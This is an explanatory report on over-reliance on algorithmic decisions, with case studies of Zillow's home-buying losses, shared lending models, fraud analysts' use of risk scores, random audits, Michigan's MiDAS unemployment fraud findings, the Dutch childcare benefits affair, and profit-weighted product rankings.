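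The overlays could account for much of the write-down. The homes Zillow sold that quarter brought in about $387,000 each, so an overlay of 4–7% on a similar home would have added roughly $15,000–27,000 to the price. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home it bought. The comparison is rough because the homes it bought may have cost more or less than those it sold, some offers may not have included an overlay, and some of the increase may have corrected offers that would otherwise have been too low.

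Former and current employees also blamed the push for growth. One told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives had wanted 50–60%, according to Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative called* (2021). The investors add that Zillow cut contractors' pay, which led contractors to turn down jobs and left Zillow with a backlog of unrenovated homes. Holding those homes longer exposed Zillow to larger losses if the market slowed.

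A high acceptance rate should have been a warning. Owners know things about their homes that are missing from a model's data, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose a company makes 200 offers, half of them 5% above a home's true value and half 5% below. If owners accept 90 of the high offers and 30 of the low ones, the company overpays by an average of 2.5%, or $10,000 on a $400,000 home. The model's errors cancel out across all 200 homes, but not across the 120 the company buys. A company that tests its model on every home in a city will therefore underestimate how much it will lose once it starts making offers.

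Zillow is a weaker example of over-reliance than it first appears. The company removed human checks on its model, but its managers also overruled the model in the direction that helped them meet their buying targets. The courts have not settled how much each decision contributed. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay investors $212.5 million, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*. The settlement still needs a court's approval, and the case was about whether Zillow misled investors, not the quality of its model.

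### When lenders share a model

If one lender wrongly rejects an applicant, another may still approve them. This is less likely when lenders use the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes about the same people (correlated errors).

In this example, five lenders each reject 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. The table shows how many such applicants would be rejected by all five if they applied to every lender.

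| How the lenders decide | Good applicants each lender rejects | Rejected by all five, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models with unrelated errors | 10% | 1 |
| Separate models, but half of the wrong rejections come from errors in a shared credit report | 10% | 5,000 |
| One shared model and cutoff | 10% | 10,000 |

Using different models does not help much if they all depend on the same faulty data. For example, an unreported credit limit could lower an applicant's score at every lender that buys the applicant's credit report.

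Wrong approvals can be correlated too. If a shared model underestimates the risk of lending to a group, every lender that uses it will lend too much to that group, and they will all lose money at about the same time. Mortgage lenders may then have to sell many repossessed homes at once, which lowers house prices and increases their losses.

A shared model can still be better for most applicants if it is accurate enough. Someone who applies to only one lender is better off with a shared model that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants than with separate models that each reject 20%. But someone who can apply to all five lenders is better off with the separate models if their errors are unrelated, because the chance that all five reject a good applicant is then only about 0.03%.

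Keys and colleagues looked at the lending rules of several of the 50 largest subprime lenders and found that nearly all used the 620 credit score cutoff. Bubb and Kaufman report that most mortgage lenders ran either Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software, even for some loans that neither company would buy. These findings show that lenders shared rules and tools, but not how often they made the same wrong decision about the same person.

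Competition can push companies toward the same rules. Bubb and Kaufman cite an account in which Freddie Mac adopted score cutoffs in 1995, and Fannie Mae began receiving loans that Freddie Mac had rejected but that passed Fannie Mae's older rules. Fannie Mae soon adopted the same cutoffs. A lender that uses different rules from its competitors may pick up good borrowers they have wrongly refused, but it will also attract the bad ones they were right to refuse, and it needs some way of telling them apart.

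A lender cannot detect correlated errors from its own records, because it rejects 10% of good applicants in every row of the table. A regulator could look for them by comparing how different lenders treated the same applicants.

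## Fraud analysts and risk scores

A fraud analyst at an online shop spends about a minute on each payment, usually without speaking to the customer, while a loan officer at the Zhejiang lender spent about half an hour with each applicant. The analyst therefore has little time to question a risk score. Two experiments with the same three analysts tested how seeing the score affects their decisions, and the results differed.

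### The review queue

For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with a large online merchant whose model scores every payment from 0 to 1,000. Their data cover 231,362 payments from autumn 2019. The merchant automatically approved payments that scored under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declined those over 617 (3.2%). Most of the rest went to analysts, along with some payments outside the 500–617 range that the merchant's rules had flagged.

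The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the approximate location of the customer's device, and the history of the card or account. They can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. About 15% of the payments in the queue are fraudulent.

Analysts can also run out of time. Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, lets a bank hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the transfer goes through. In *PixSim*, a simulation of this system (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), 52% of the alerts raised under one fixed rule expired before an analyst dealt with them. Scheduling the same number of working hours to match when alerts arrive cut this to 2%. Better scheduling might therefore prevent some wrong approvals without changing how analysts treat the score.

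### Counting errors in dollars

Amarasinghe and colleagues judged the analysts by "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue if every decision were right

They assume that an honest $100 payment is worth $400 to the merchant, $100 now and $300 in later purchases. Blocking it carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, so it costs:

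0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80

Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300. This covers the lost goods, the refund, the card processor's fees and penalties, and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper lists this penalty as −3 times the payment, but its formula adds it to the losses, so it has to be read as +3.)

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in a longer version with the same title, explain where these numbers came from. They based the value of later purchases on how often customers returned within a year, and the fraud penalty and the chance of losing a customer on what the analysts told them. The 50% is a guess, because the data did not show how often a blocked customer paid another way. They report that their findings held when they varied the numbers. The measure counts revenue, not profit, so a merchant with thin margins would lose less than $80 by blocking an honest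 payment.

Suppose the queue contains 1,000 payments of $100 each, of which 150 are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 850 × $400 = $340,000.

| Policy | Right decisions | Loss | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 850 | $45,000 | 13.2% |
| Decline everything | 150 | $68,000 | 20.0% |
| Catch 75 frauds, but block 100 honest payments | 825 | $30,500 | 9.0% |

The third policy's results are close to the analysts'. It is less accurate than approving every payment, but it loses $14,500 less. At these costs, an analyst should decline a payment once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21% (80 / 380), even though most payments near that threshold are legitimate.

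### What the score changed

The analysts reviewed 500 payments in each of seven conditions. First they saw only the payment data, then the data and the score, and then the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs that had most influenced the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. Three standard methods, TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME, produced the real explanations. The researchers also tested explanations made of randomly chosen inputs, and explanations made of irrelevant inputs such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

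| Information shown | Dollar regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Payments escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
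| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

Showing the score cut the average time per payment by 28 seconds, mostly because analysts escalated fewer payments. The average includes an extra ten minutes for each escalated payment, to allow for the senior analyst's work. Without the score, analysts escalated 5.9% of payments, so escalations account for about 35 of the 79 seconds. With the score, they account for about 13 of the 51 seconds. The analysts' own reviewing time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38.

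The score also doubled the share of decisions on which analysts said "I'm sure", from 12% to 24%. They became more accurate because they blocked fewer honest payments while catching about the same share of frauds. Blocking an honest payment costs less than missing a fraud, so dollar regret fell by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A follow-up, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), estimated the analysts' regret with the score at 9.2% (90% confidence interval 6.8% to 11.2%).

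Explanations made the analysts even more confident. They were sure of 27% of their decisions with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. But none of the three explanation methods reduced dollar regret, and two significantly slowed the analysts down. The analysts caught fewer frauds with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each condition contained only about 75 frauds.

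Random explanations worked about as well as real ones. The analysts noticed something was wrong with the random explanations, rating the information as worse than when they had no explanation, but they did not escalate more payments. Even the real explanations failed to help, and Martin and colleagues suggest this may be because the explanations contained little that was not already in the payment data. They trained separate models to detect fraud with and without each type of explanation, and found no significant difference.

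The order of the conditions may have affected these results. All three analysts began without the score and saw the random and irrelevant explanations last, so practice could have made them faster and more confident. By the end they may also have learned to ignore explanations. One analyst reported no longer using explanations that made no sense, while another kept double-checking them.

### Did the analysts over-rely on the score?

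The experiment shows that analysts can become more confident without making better decisions. It does not directly measure over-reliance, because the researchers did not report how often analysts followed a wrong score. A wrong score is also hard to define in this queue. A payment that scores 560 is there because the merchant will not approve or decline it on the score alone, so the analyst has no clear recommendation to follow.

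Martin and colleagues tested how well the score predicted the analysts' decisions when the analysts also had explanations. About 70–73% of the time, a payment that an analyst had called fraudulent had a higher score than one that the analyst had not. The analysts may have been following the score, or they may have reached similar conclusions from the same evidence.

The analysts seem to have made better decisions than the model would have made alone. On the 500 payments they reviewed with only the data and the score, their dollar regret was 9.2%, while the model's would have been 13.3%. They also did at least slightly better than the model in each of the three conditions with real explanations. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the scoring favored the analysts by counting every payment they escalated as a correct decision.

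The earlier experiment's results look more like over-reliance. Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested the same three analysts at the same merchant in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Showing them the score cut their average time from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, but also cut their accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0%. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

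Half of the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the real queue. Analysts who were used to the real queue would have expected far fewer frauds, and a middling score may have wrongly reassured them. The experiment also gave them no option to escalate.

The higher share of frauds does not explain why the score made accuracy worse, although it does make missed frauds count for more in the accuracy figures. If the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of honest payments in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would still have fallen, from about 77% without the score to 72% with it. In the later experiment, it rose from 77% to 82%. Either the analysts used the score differently in the two experiments or chance played a large part. The earlier experiment had only 200 payments in each of these two conditions, and the drop in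 accuracy was borderline significant (p = 0.08).

Jesus and colleagues also measured agreement on a small set of payments that all three analysts reviewed. Pairs of analysts agreed 77% of the time without the score and 63% of the time with it. This is hard to reconcile with simple deference, because analysts who all followed the score should have agreed more often when they saw it.

### Blocked payments leave little evidence

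A merchant rarely learns which of its blocked payments were honest, just as a lender rarely learns which refused applicants would have repaid. When a fraudulent payment goes through, the real cardholder usually disputes the charge. A blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute, though a few honest customers complain or try another card.

A fraud model's mistake can persist if the next model is trained only on approved payments. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that orders shipped to hotels are usually fraudulent, and it blocks all 1,000 of them in a month, although only 50 are fraudulent. The merchant turns away 950 honest customers, and the next model's training data contain no hotel orders that could correct the error.

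Blocked payments can leave a large gap in the data. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud system at eBay on about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without them. For the blocked payments, they based the reward on the score eBay's newest risk model gave each one. A language model wrote the reward formula. It could have compared the newest scores with the older ones that had led to the blocks, but it left the older scores out as stale.

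Qu and colleagues compared systems at settings that each caught about 80% of the fraud by value. Of the money that the new system blocked, 55% was fraudulent, compared with 47% for eBay's existing model and about 50% for a system trained only on approved payments. This is a useful gain, but they measured it on payments with known outcomes, so it does not show how well the system judges the kind of payment that eBay used to block. The newest risk model could also share the old models' mistakes, and the new system would then learn them again.

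### When the analyst's decision becomes the label

Analysts' decisions can fill some of the gaps in the data, but only if those decisions are correct. Suppose a model flags 100 payments, of which 60 are fraudulent. If an analyst agrees with every flag, all 100 are recorded as fraud and the model appears to be right every time. If a more careful analyst clears 20 of the 40 honest payments, the model appears to be right 80% of the time. The more an analyst over-relies on the model, the more accurate the model appears, and the less reason a manager has to check either. If the merchant then trains its next model on the over-reliant analyst's decisions, the new model will learn to flag the same honest customers.

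Investigators' caution can also distort the labels that models learn from. *AMLgentex* (2025), a paper on money laundering, notes that investigators who face many false alarms may report a transaction just to be safe. The bank's model then learns from that report as if it were a confirmed crime, and the authorities give too little feedback to correct the error.

Labels can also repeat a system's failure to catch fraud. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, includes a task about couriers who steal orders. A risk engine had warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, 199 of whom were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it never deactivated were also thieves, so it had stopped only 44% of the thieves it had warned.

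OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained new models on labels taken from the engine's past deactivations and from thefts that staff had confirmed. The models scored 0.932 against those labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score is weak evidence of how well they could find the thieves the engine had missed. The instructions had recommended these labels, and Astra noted that they were only a proxy.

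The cycle can also improve models. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) studies how a model's recommendations influence human decisions that are then used to train the next model. In its experiment, people solved puzzles about packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, and they improved on the recommendations of models at many levels of quality. If fraud analysts do the same, each new model can learn from better labels than the last, but if they mostly copy the score, their labels add almost nothing. It is harder for fraud teams to tell which is happening, because the puzzles had known best answers, whereas teams usually can't confirm whether a blocked payment was fraudulent.

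### Random audits

A merchant can get more trustworthy labels by checking payments at random instead of checking only those the model flags. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes making automation depend on such checks. The merchant sets a maximum error rate, such as 2% fraud among automatically approved payments. It may automate approvals in a range of scores only while recent random audits show, with enough statistical confidence, that the error rate in that range is below the limit. Analysts review all other payments.

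Deng tested this on a public set of online payments. On one day, the system had results from 6,643 earlier audits, which had found 85 frauds (1.3%). Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 1.9%, which was still under the limit. The system therefore approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically and sent the other 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the 2,777 approved payments, 41 (1.5%) were fraudulent. The audits never provided enough evidence to justify automatic blocking in this dataset.

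Audits take up analysts' time, which automation is supposed to save. The table shows how total workload changed with the share of payments chosen for audit when results took three days to arrive.

| Payments chosen for audit | Payments that a person reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, there was too little evidence to automate as many payments, so analysts handled more of them. Above 10%, the extra audits took more work than they saved. The best rate was different in Deng's other datasets.

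Old audits may not describe today's fraud. Deng proves that they cannot guarantee the current error rate unless the merchant assumes a limit on how fast it can change. When Deng assumed no change, the system could automate 84.4% of the payments, but only 5.4% when he allowed for the fraud rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day.

Deng simulated the audits with past payments whose outcomes were known, so every audit gave the right answer. A real analyst who can see the score during an audit may simply agree with it, so hiding the score would make sense. Blocked payments are harder to audit, because someone has to contact the customer or the merchant has to let some of the payments through.

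Letting blocked payments through to learn which are fraudulent is expensive. Suppose a merchant releases 100 blocked payments of $100 each, and 60 are fraudulent. With Amarasinghe and colleagues' cost figures, the merchant loses $18,000 on the fraudulent payments and saves $3,200 on the legitimate ones, a net cost of $14,800. The merchant could reduce this cost by releasing only small payments, but would then learn less about large ones.

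### Sending disagreements to a person

Another approach is to have two systems judge the same payment and involve a person when they disagree. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tried this with a conventional fraud model and an AI agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open language model. The agent could look up the transaction, the fraud model's score and the reasons for it, the accounts involved, and similar past cases. It then gave a verdict and explained it in writing. The test used 60 synthetic cases in which the fraud model was uncertain, half of them fraudulent.

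The model alone was right in 43 cases and the agent in 39. The agent overruled the model eight times, each time clearing a payment that the model had flagged as fraudulent, partly because it resembled a past legitimate payment. Six of those changes were wrong. In one case the agent described the model's score as the strongest evidence but still cleared a fraudulent transfer of more than 400,000. Its rationales were coherent even when it was wrong. An analyst who reads such a rationale could become more confident in a bad decision, just as explanations made the merchant's analysts more confident without helping them.

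Sharma's rule sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the model and the model's score was fairly decisive. It picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. But Sharma designed the rule after looking at these cases, so it may do worse on new ones. The agent was right in 39 of the other 58 cases, or 67%, still below the model's 72% on the full set. The merchant would have done about as well without the agent, unless its notes saved the analysts time.

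Better agents would presumably make fewer bad changes, but disagreement can only reveal errors that the two systems do not share. The model was wrong in 17 of the 60 cases, and the agent corrected two of them. In the other 15, both gave the same wrong answer, so even sending every disagreement to a person would have missed them. A random audit could find some of these errors because it does not depend on either system flagging a problem.

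## Fraud flags treated as proof

A fairly accurate fraud detection system can still flag more honest people than dishonest ones. If 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest claims, about 85% of the claims it flags are honest.

| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 |

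Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged claims, or about 15%, are fraudulent. An agency that treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse more than five people for each fraudster it caught.

An inquiry can separate fraudsters from honest people only if it finds something that differs between them. Suppose the agency sends a questionnaire to everyone it has flagged and treats silence as an admission. If 40% of each group fail to reply, the agency will penalise 360 fraudsters and 1,980 honest people, so only 15% of those penalised will be guilty, the same share as among those flagged. Even if 80% of the fraudsters failed to reply, that share would rise only to 27%.

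The online merchant's review queue also contained about 15% fraud, but its analysts could clear a payment, and a customer whose payment was wrongly rejected usually lost one purchase. Government agencies in Michigan and the Netherlands made similar mistakes about people's income.

### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to process unemployment claims. Until August 2015, the agency also let it decide whether claimants had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it ran on fixed decision rules.

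MiDAS compared what claimants reported with what employers said they had paid. One of its formulas, which vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* calls "income-spreading", averaged a person's pay for a quarter over every week of that quarter. If someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks and then lost their job, the formula would spread the $6,500 over 13 weeks, so the person would appear to have earned $500 a week even in the eight weeks without work.

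When the records did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper, and if they missed the deadline, the system recorded the case as intentional fraud. It did the same for some multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant had said that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no way of assessing intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

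The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

### What Michigan's staff could change

Agency employees could carry out any of these steps except creating the questionnaire. But they used the same decision rules as the computer, so an employee who opened a case with no reply was also supposed to find fraud.

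CSG, a consulting company that advised the agency, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner make the final one. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, which would have made agreeing easier. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because doing so seemed too punitive. Some employees evidently had doubts, but the agency set up a process that could run without employees. It also ignored CSG's advice to tell claimants clearly that they had to answer the questionnaire.

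It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a person or a system made a decision. An agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs. But the system logged the steps as automatic, and they took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The state later reviewed every fraud finding from this period that claimants had not appealed. The table uses figures from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

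| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

A widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases. The number of people is less certain than the number of cases because some people had more than one case. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people at about 40,000.

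More than three-quarters of the wrong findings came from cases that the computer decided alone. In these cases, the institution, rather than any employee, relied too heavily on the computer.

Investigators did better, but this comparison does not show how much they helped, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases and the figures leave out anyone they cleared. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), these cases had involved both staff work and contact with the claimant. Reviewers still reversed almost half of the findings, so having a person involved did not reliably prevent wrong findings.

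In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The mistake was to treat the flag as proof of dishonesty. Someone who had received an extra $1,000 by accident should have owed $1,000, but with the highest penalty they would have owed $5,000.

### What the Michigan claimants lost

The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. It told Mendyk that she owed $32,748, and took almost $6,000 of it from her tax refunds and wages. Both women filed for bankruptcy. Mendyk's case shows why "wrongly accused" can be hard to define. She said she had reported the wrong wages by mistake, but later signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70.

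Carr reports that other claimants lost their homes and that some were still failing credit checks years later. A false accusation by one agency can therefore affect how an unrelated lender treats the same person. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people and was refunding $20.8 million.

In a 2017 settlement of one lawsuit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to suspend collections and review its automated findings. The agency said it had required trained staff to review every potential fraud case since August 2015 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair process. The justices did not decide whether the claimants' account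 was true. In January 2024 a lower court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Nationality was one of the model's inputs. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) explains that tax employees examined the high-risk applications by hand and could ask parents for more information. Amnesty International reports that the authority asked parents for further evidence without telling them what was wrong or missing.

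The model estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, not that it was fraudulent. But from 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the costs, according to NL Times (2020). Telling employees to trust the score less would not have prevented this, because an employee could check a file carefully, find a genuine mistake and still label an honest parent a fraudster.

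The authority stopped parents' benefits without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as they fell behind, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, although this figure does not show how many they would have removed anyway.

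The number of people wrongly accused is disputed. The government compensated 44,000 people, but sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains that these parents qualified because the authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without a warning letter, although its records showed that many had received one. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the claim, but said it could not give a reliable number without reassessing every file.

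A parliamentary report in December 2020 called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch privacy regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million and called its use of data on applicants' dual nationality unlawful and discriminatory, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry into the affair, blames all three branches of government. Parliament had passed laws that erased the difference between fraud and mistakes, and the courts knew how harsh the results were but did not protect people. Agencies also had a financial incentive to look for fraud even where there was none, because they could count the money they recovered. The inquiry found that unsubstantiated risk scores had made the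 harm worse, but they were one cause among several.

The tax authority may not have fixed its models. The campaign group Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) says the privacy regulator investigated algorithms the tax authority uses for jobs such as checking tax returns, and found half of them unsubstantiated and discriminatory. The tax authority considers this finding exaggerated.

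### Did officials trust the score too much?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to an algorithm when other evidence contradicts it. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from human consultants. They told both groups that it was 95% accurate.

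The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. The table shows how many let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

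Most participants rejected the score, whether it came from the algorithm or the consultants. In the first two experiments, the differences between the two sources could easily be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm. None of the experiments found a general automation bias.

The second experiment, on teachers' contracts in Romeo and Conti's review, also tested for stereotyping. Participants let the lowest-scoring teacher go 12.3% of the time if she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when all three names were typically Dutch. The evidence is fairly weak because the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.04, or 0.08 on the usual two-sided test). The gap was about seven percentage points when the advice came from consultants and one point when it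 came from an algorithm, but this contrast could be chance too.

The third experiment found the opposite. Civil servants let the lowest-scoring teacher go 5.0% of the time if the name was Moroccan and 8.3% if it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment in February 2021, weeks after the government resigned. They think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The scandal may also explain why civil servants distrusted the algorithm, since those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were about as likely to follow the algorithm as to follow the consultants. But participants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially as the survey panel had links to the government.

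These results make blind trust in computers a poor explanation for the benefits affair, but they don't rule it out. The civil servants' answers after the scandal don't show how tax employees behaved before it. Participants also had a written evaluation that contradicted the score, whereas a tax employee might have had no evidence in a family's favour until the parents supplied it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the affair as a case of human prejudice reinforcing a biased model. That is plausible, since the privacy regulator found that both the automated selection and the employees' own investigations were discriminatory. But even an unprejudiced employee who distrusted the model would have had to apply a law that punished small mistakes severely.

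### The cost of contesting a flag

An employee who doubts a flag may be able to dismiss it in a minute, but the flagged person has to find out about it, work out what they are accused of, and prove they did not do it.

Teddy Broe, one of the claimants in the Michigan Supreme Court case, had stopped checking his online benefits account because he was no longer receiving benefits. The agency sent its notices there, and he missed the deadline to appeal. By the time he wrote to the agency, it was demanding more than $8,000. It rejected his appeal as late and took his tax refunds, then reconsidered and returned the money. Grant Bauserman met every deadline after the agency demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014. The agency still took his tax refund the following June and did not cancel the demand until the end of September.

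Michigan claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and finally a court. A 2023 federal appeals ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), relied partly on these steps when it granted two agency supervisors immunity from suit by Cahoo and three other claimants. The judges reasoned that the agency had sent all four claimants notices and had waited months or years before taking any money. They did not decide whether the notices satisfied the Constitution.

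Few people used these rights. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, or about 7%. Reviewers later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, so the absence of an appeal was poor evidence that a finding was correct.

An innocent person can have good reason to pay rather than contest a demand. Suppose a lawyer costs $2,000, which the person can't recover, and gives them an 80% chance of winning. Contesting the demand saves money on average only if the demand exceeds $2,500 (0.8 × $2,500 = $2,000). An agency could therefore collect many smaller debts that people do not owe. Carr reports that many Michigan claimants spent their refunds on legal fees from their appeals.

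Bank customers can face a similar problem when a bank freezes their money, because they may need it to keep going while they dispute the freeze. Place (2026) reports in *Frozen or stolen?* on Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego whose account Bank of America closed with about $50,000 inside. Horn says this almost ruined his business, and 18 months later he was suing to get the money back. His case shows the harm a freeze can do, but it is not evidence of over-reliance because it has not been established that an automated alert led to the freeze or that the bank was wrong.

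Banks could make wrong flags less harmful by freezing less money. India's central bank has proposed that banks freeze only the disputed funds in suspected cyber fraud cases, and give customers 20 days to prove that their transactions are genuine before involving the police, according to Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026). If a $500 payment into a $50,000 account looked suspicious, the customer could still use the other $49,500 but would have to prove that the payment was genuine.

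## Product recommendations and rankings

Unlike a bank, which usually loses money when its fraud model makes a mistake, a shop may earn more from a bad recommendation. For example, a customer may buy an expensive product when a cheaper one would have suited them better. Customers can reject a recommendation with a click, but they usually don't know whether the shop chose the product for their benefit or its own.

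### How a ranking can serve the seller

To put products in order, a recommender system gives each one a score. In a simple version, the score adds the shop's profit to the shopper's benefit, meaning what the product is worth to that shopper minus its price:

score = benefit to the shopper + *w* × profit to the shop

The weight *w* sets how much the shop's profit counts. The table shows made-up scores of three pairs of headphones for one shopper.

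| Headphones | Benefit to the shopper | Profit to the shop | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $4 | 30 | 34 | 54 |
| B | $26 | $10 | 26 | 36 | 86 |
| C | $15 | $12 | 15 | 27 | 87 |

When *w* is 0, A comes first. When *w* is 1, B comes first, and a shopper who buys it gives up $4 of benefit. When *w* is 6, C comes first, and a shopper who buys it gives up $15. An advertiser's fee can have the same effect, because it adds to the shop's profit. The shopper sees only the order, and can't tell whether B is first because it is profitable or because the shop thinks it suits them best.

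Recommending a product makes people more likely to choose it, beyond the effect of making them aware of it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. The researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated as the best matches for each user into three groups. Users watched about 1.2% of the films in the control group, 1.4% of those the researchers only asked them about, and 3.0% of those in the group the site could recommend. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. This helps users if the prediction is honest, but a shop could exploit the same trust.

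### Why a firm recommends too widely

*Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows that a firm can profit from recommending a product to people who will dislike it, even when shoppers know exactly how often the firm does this.

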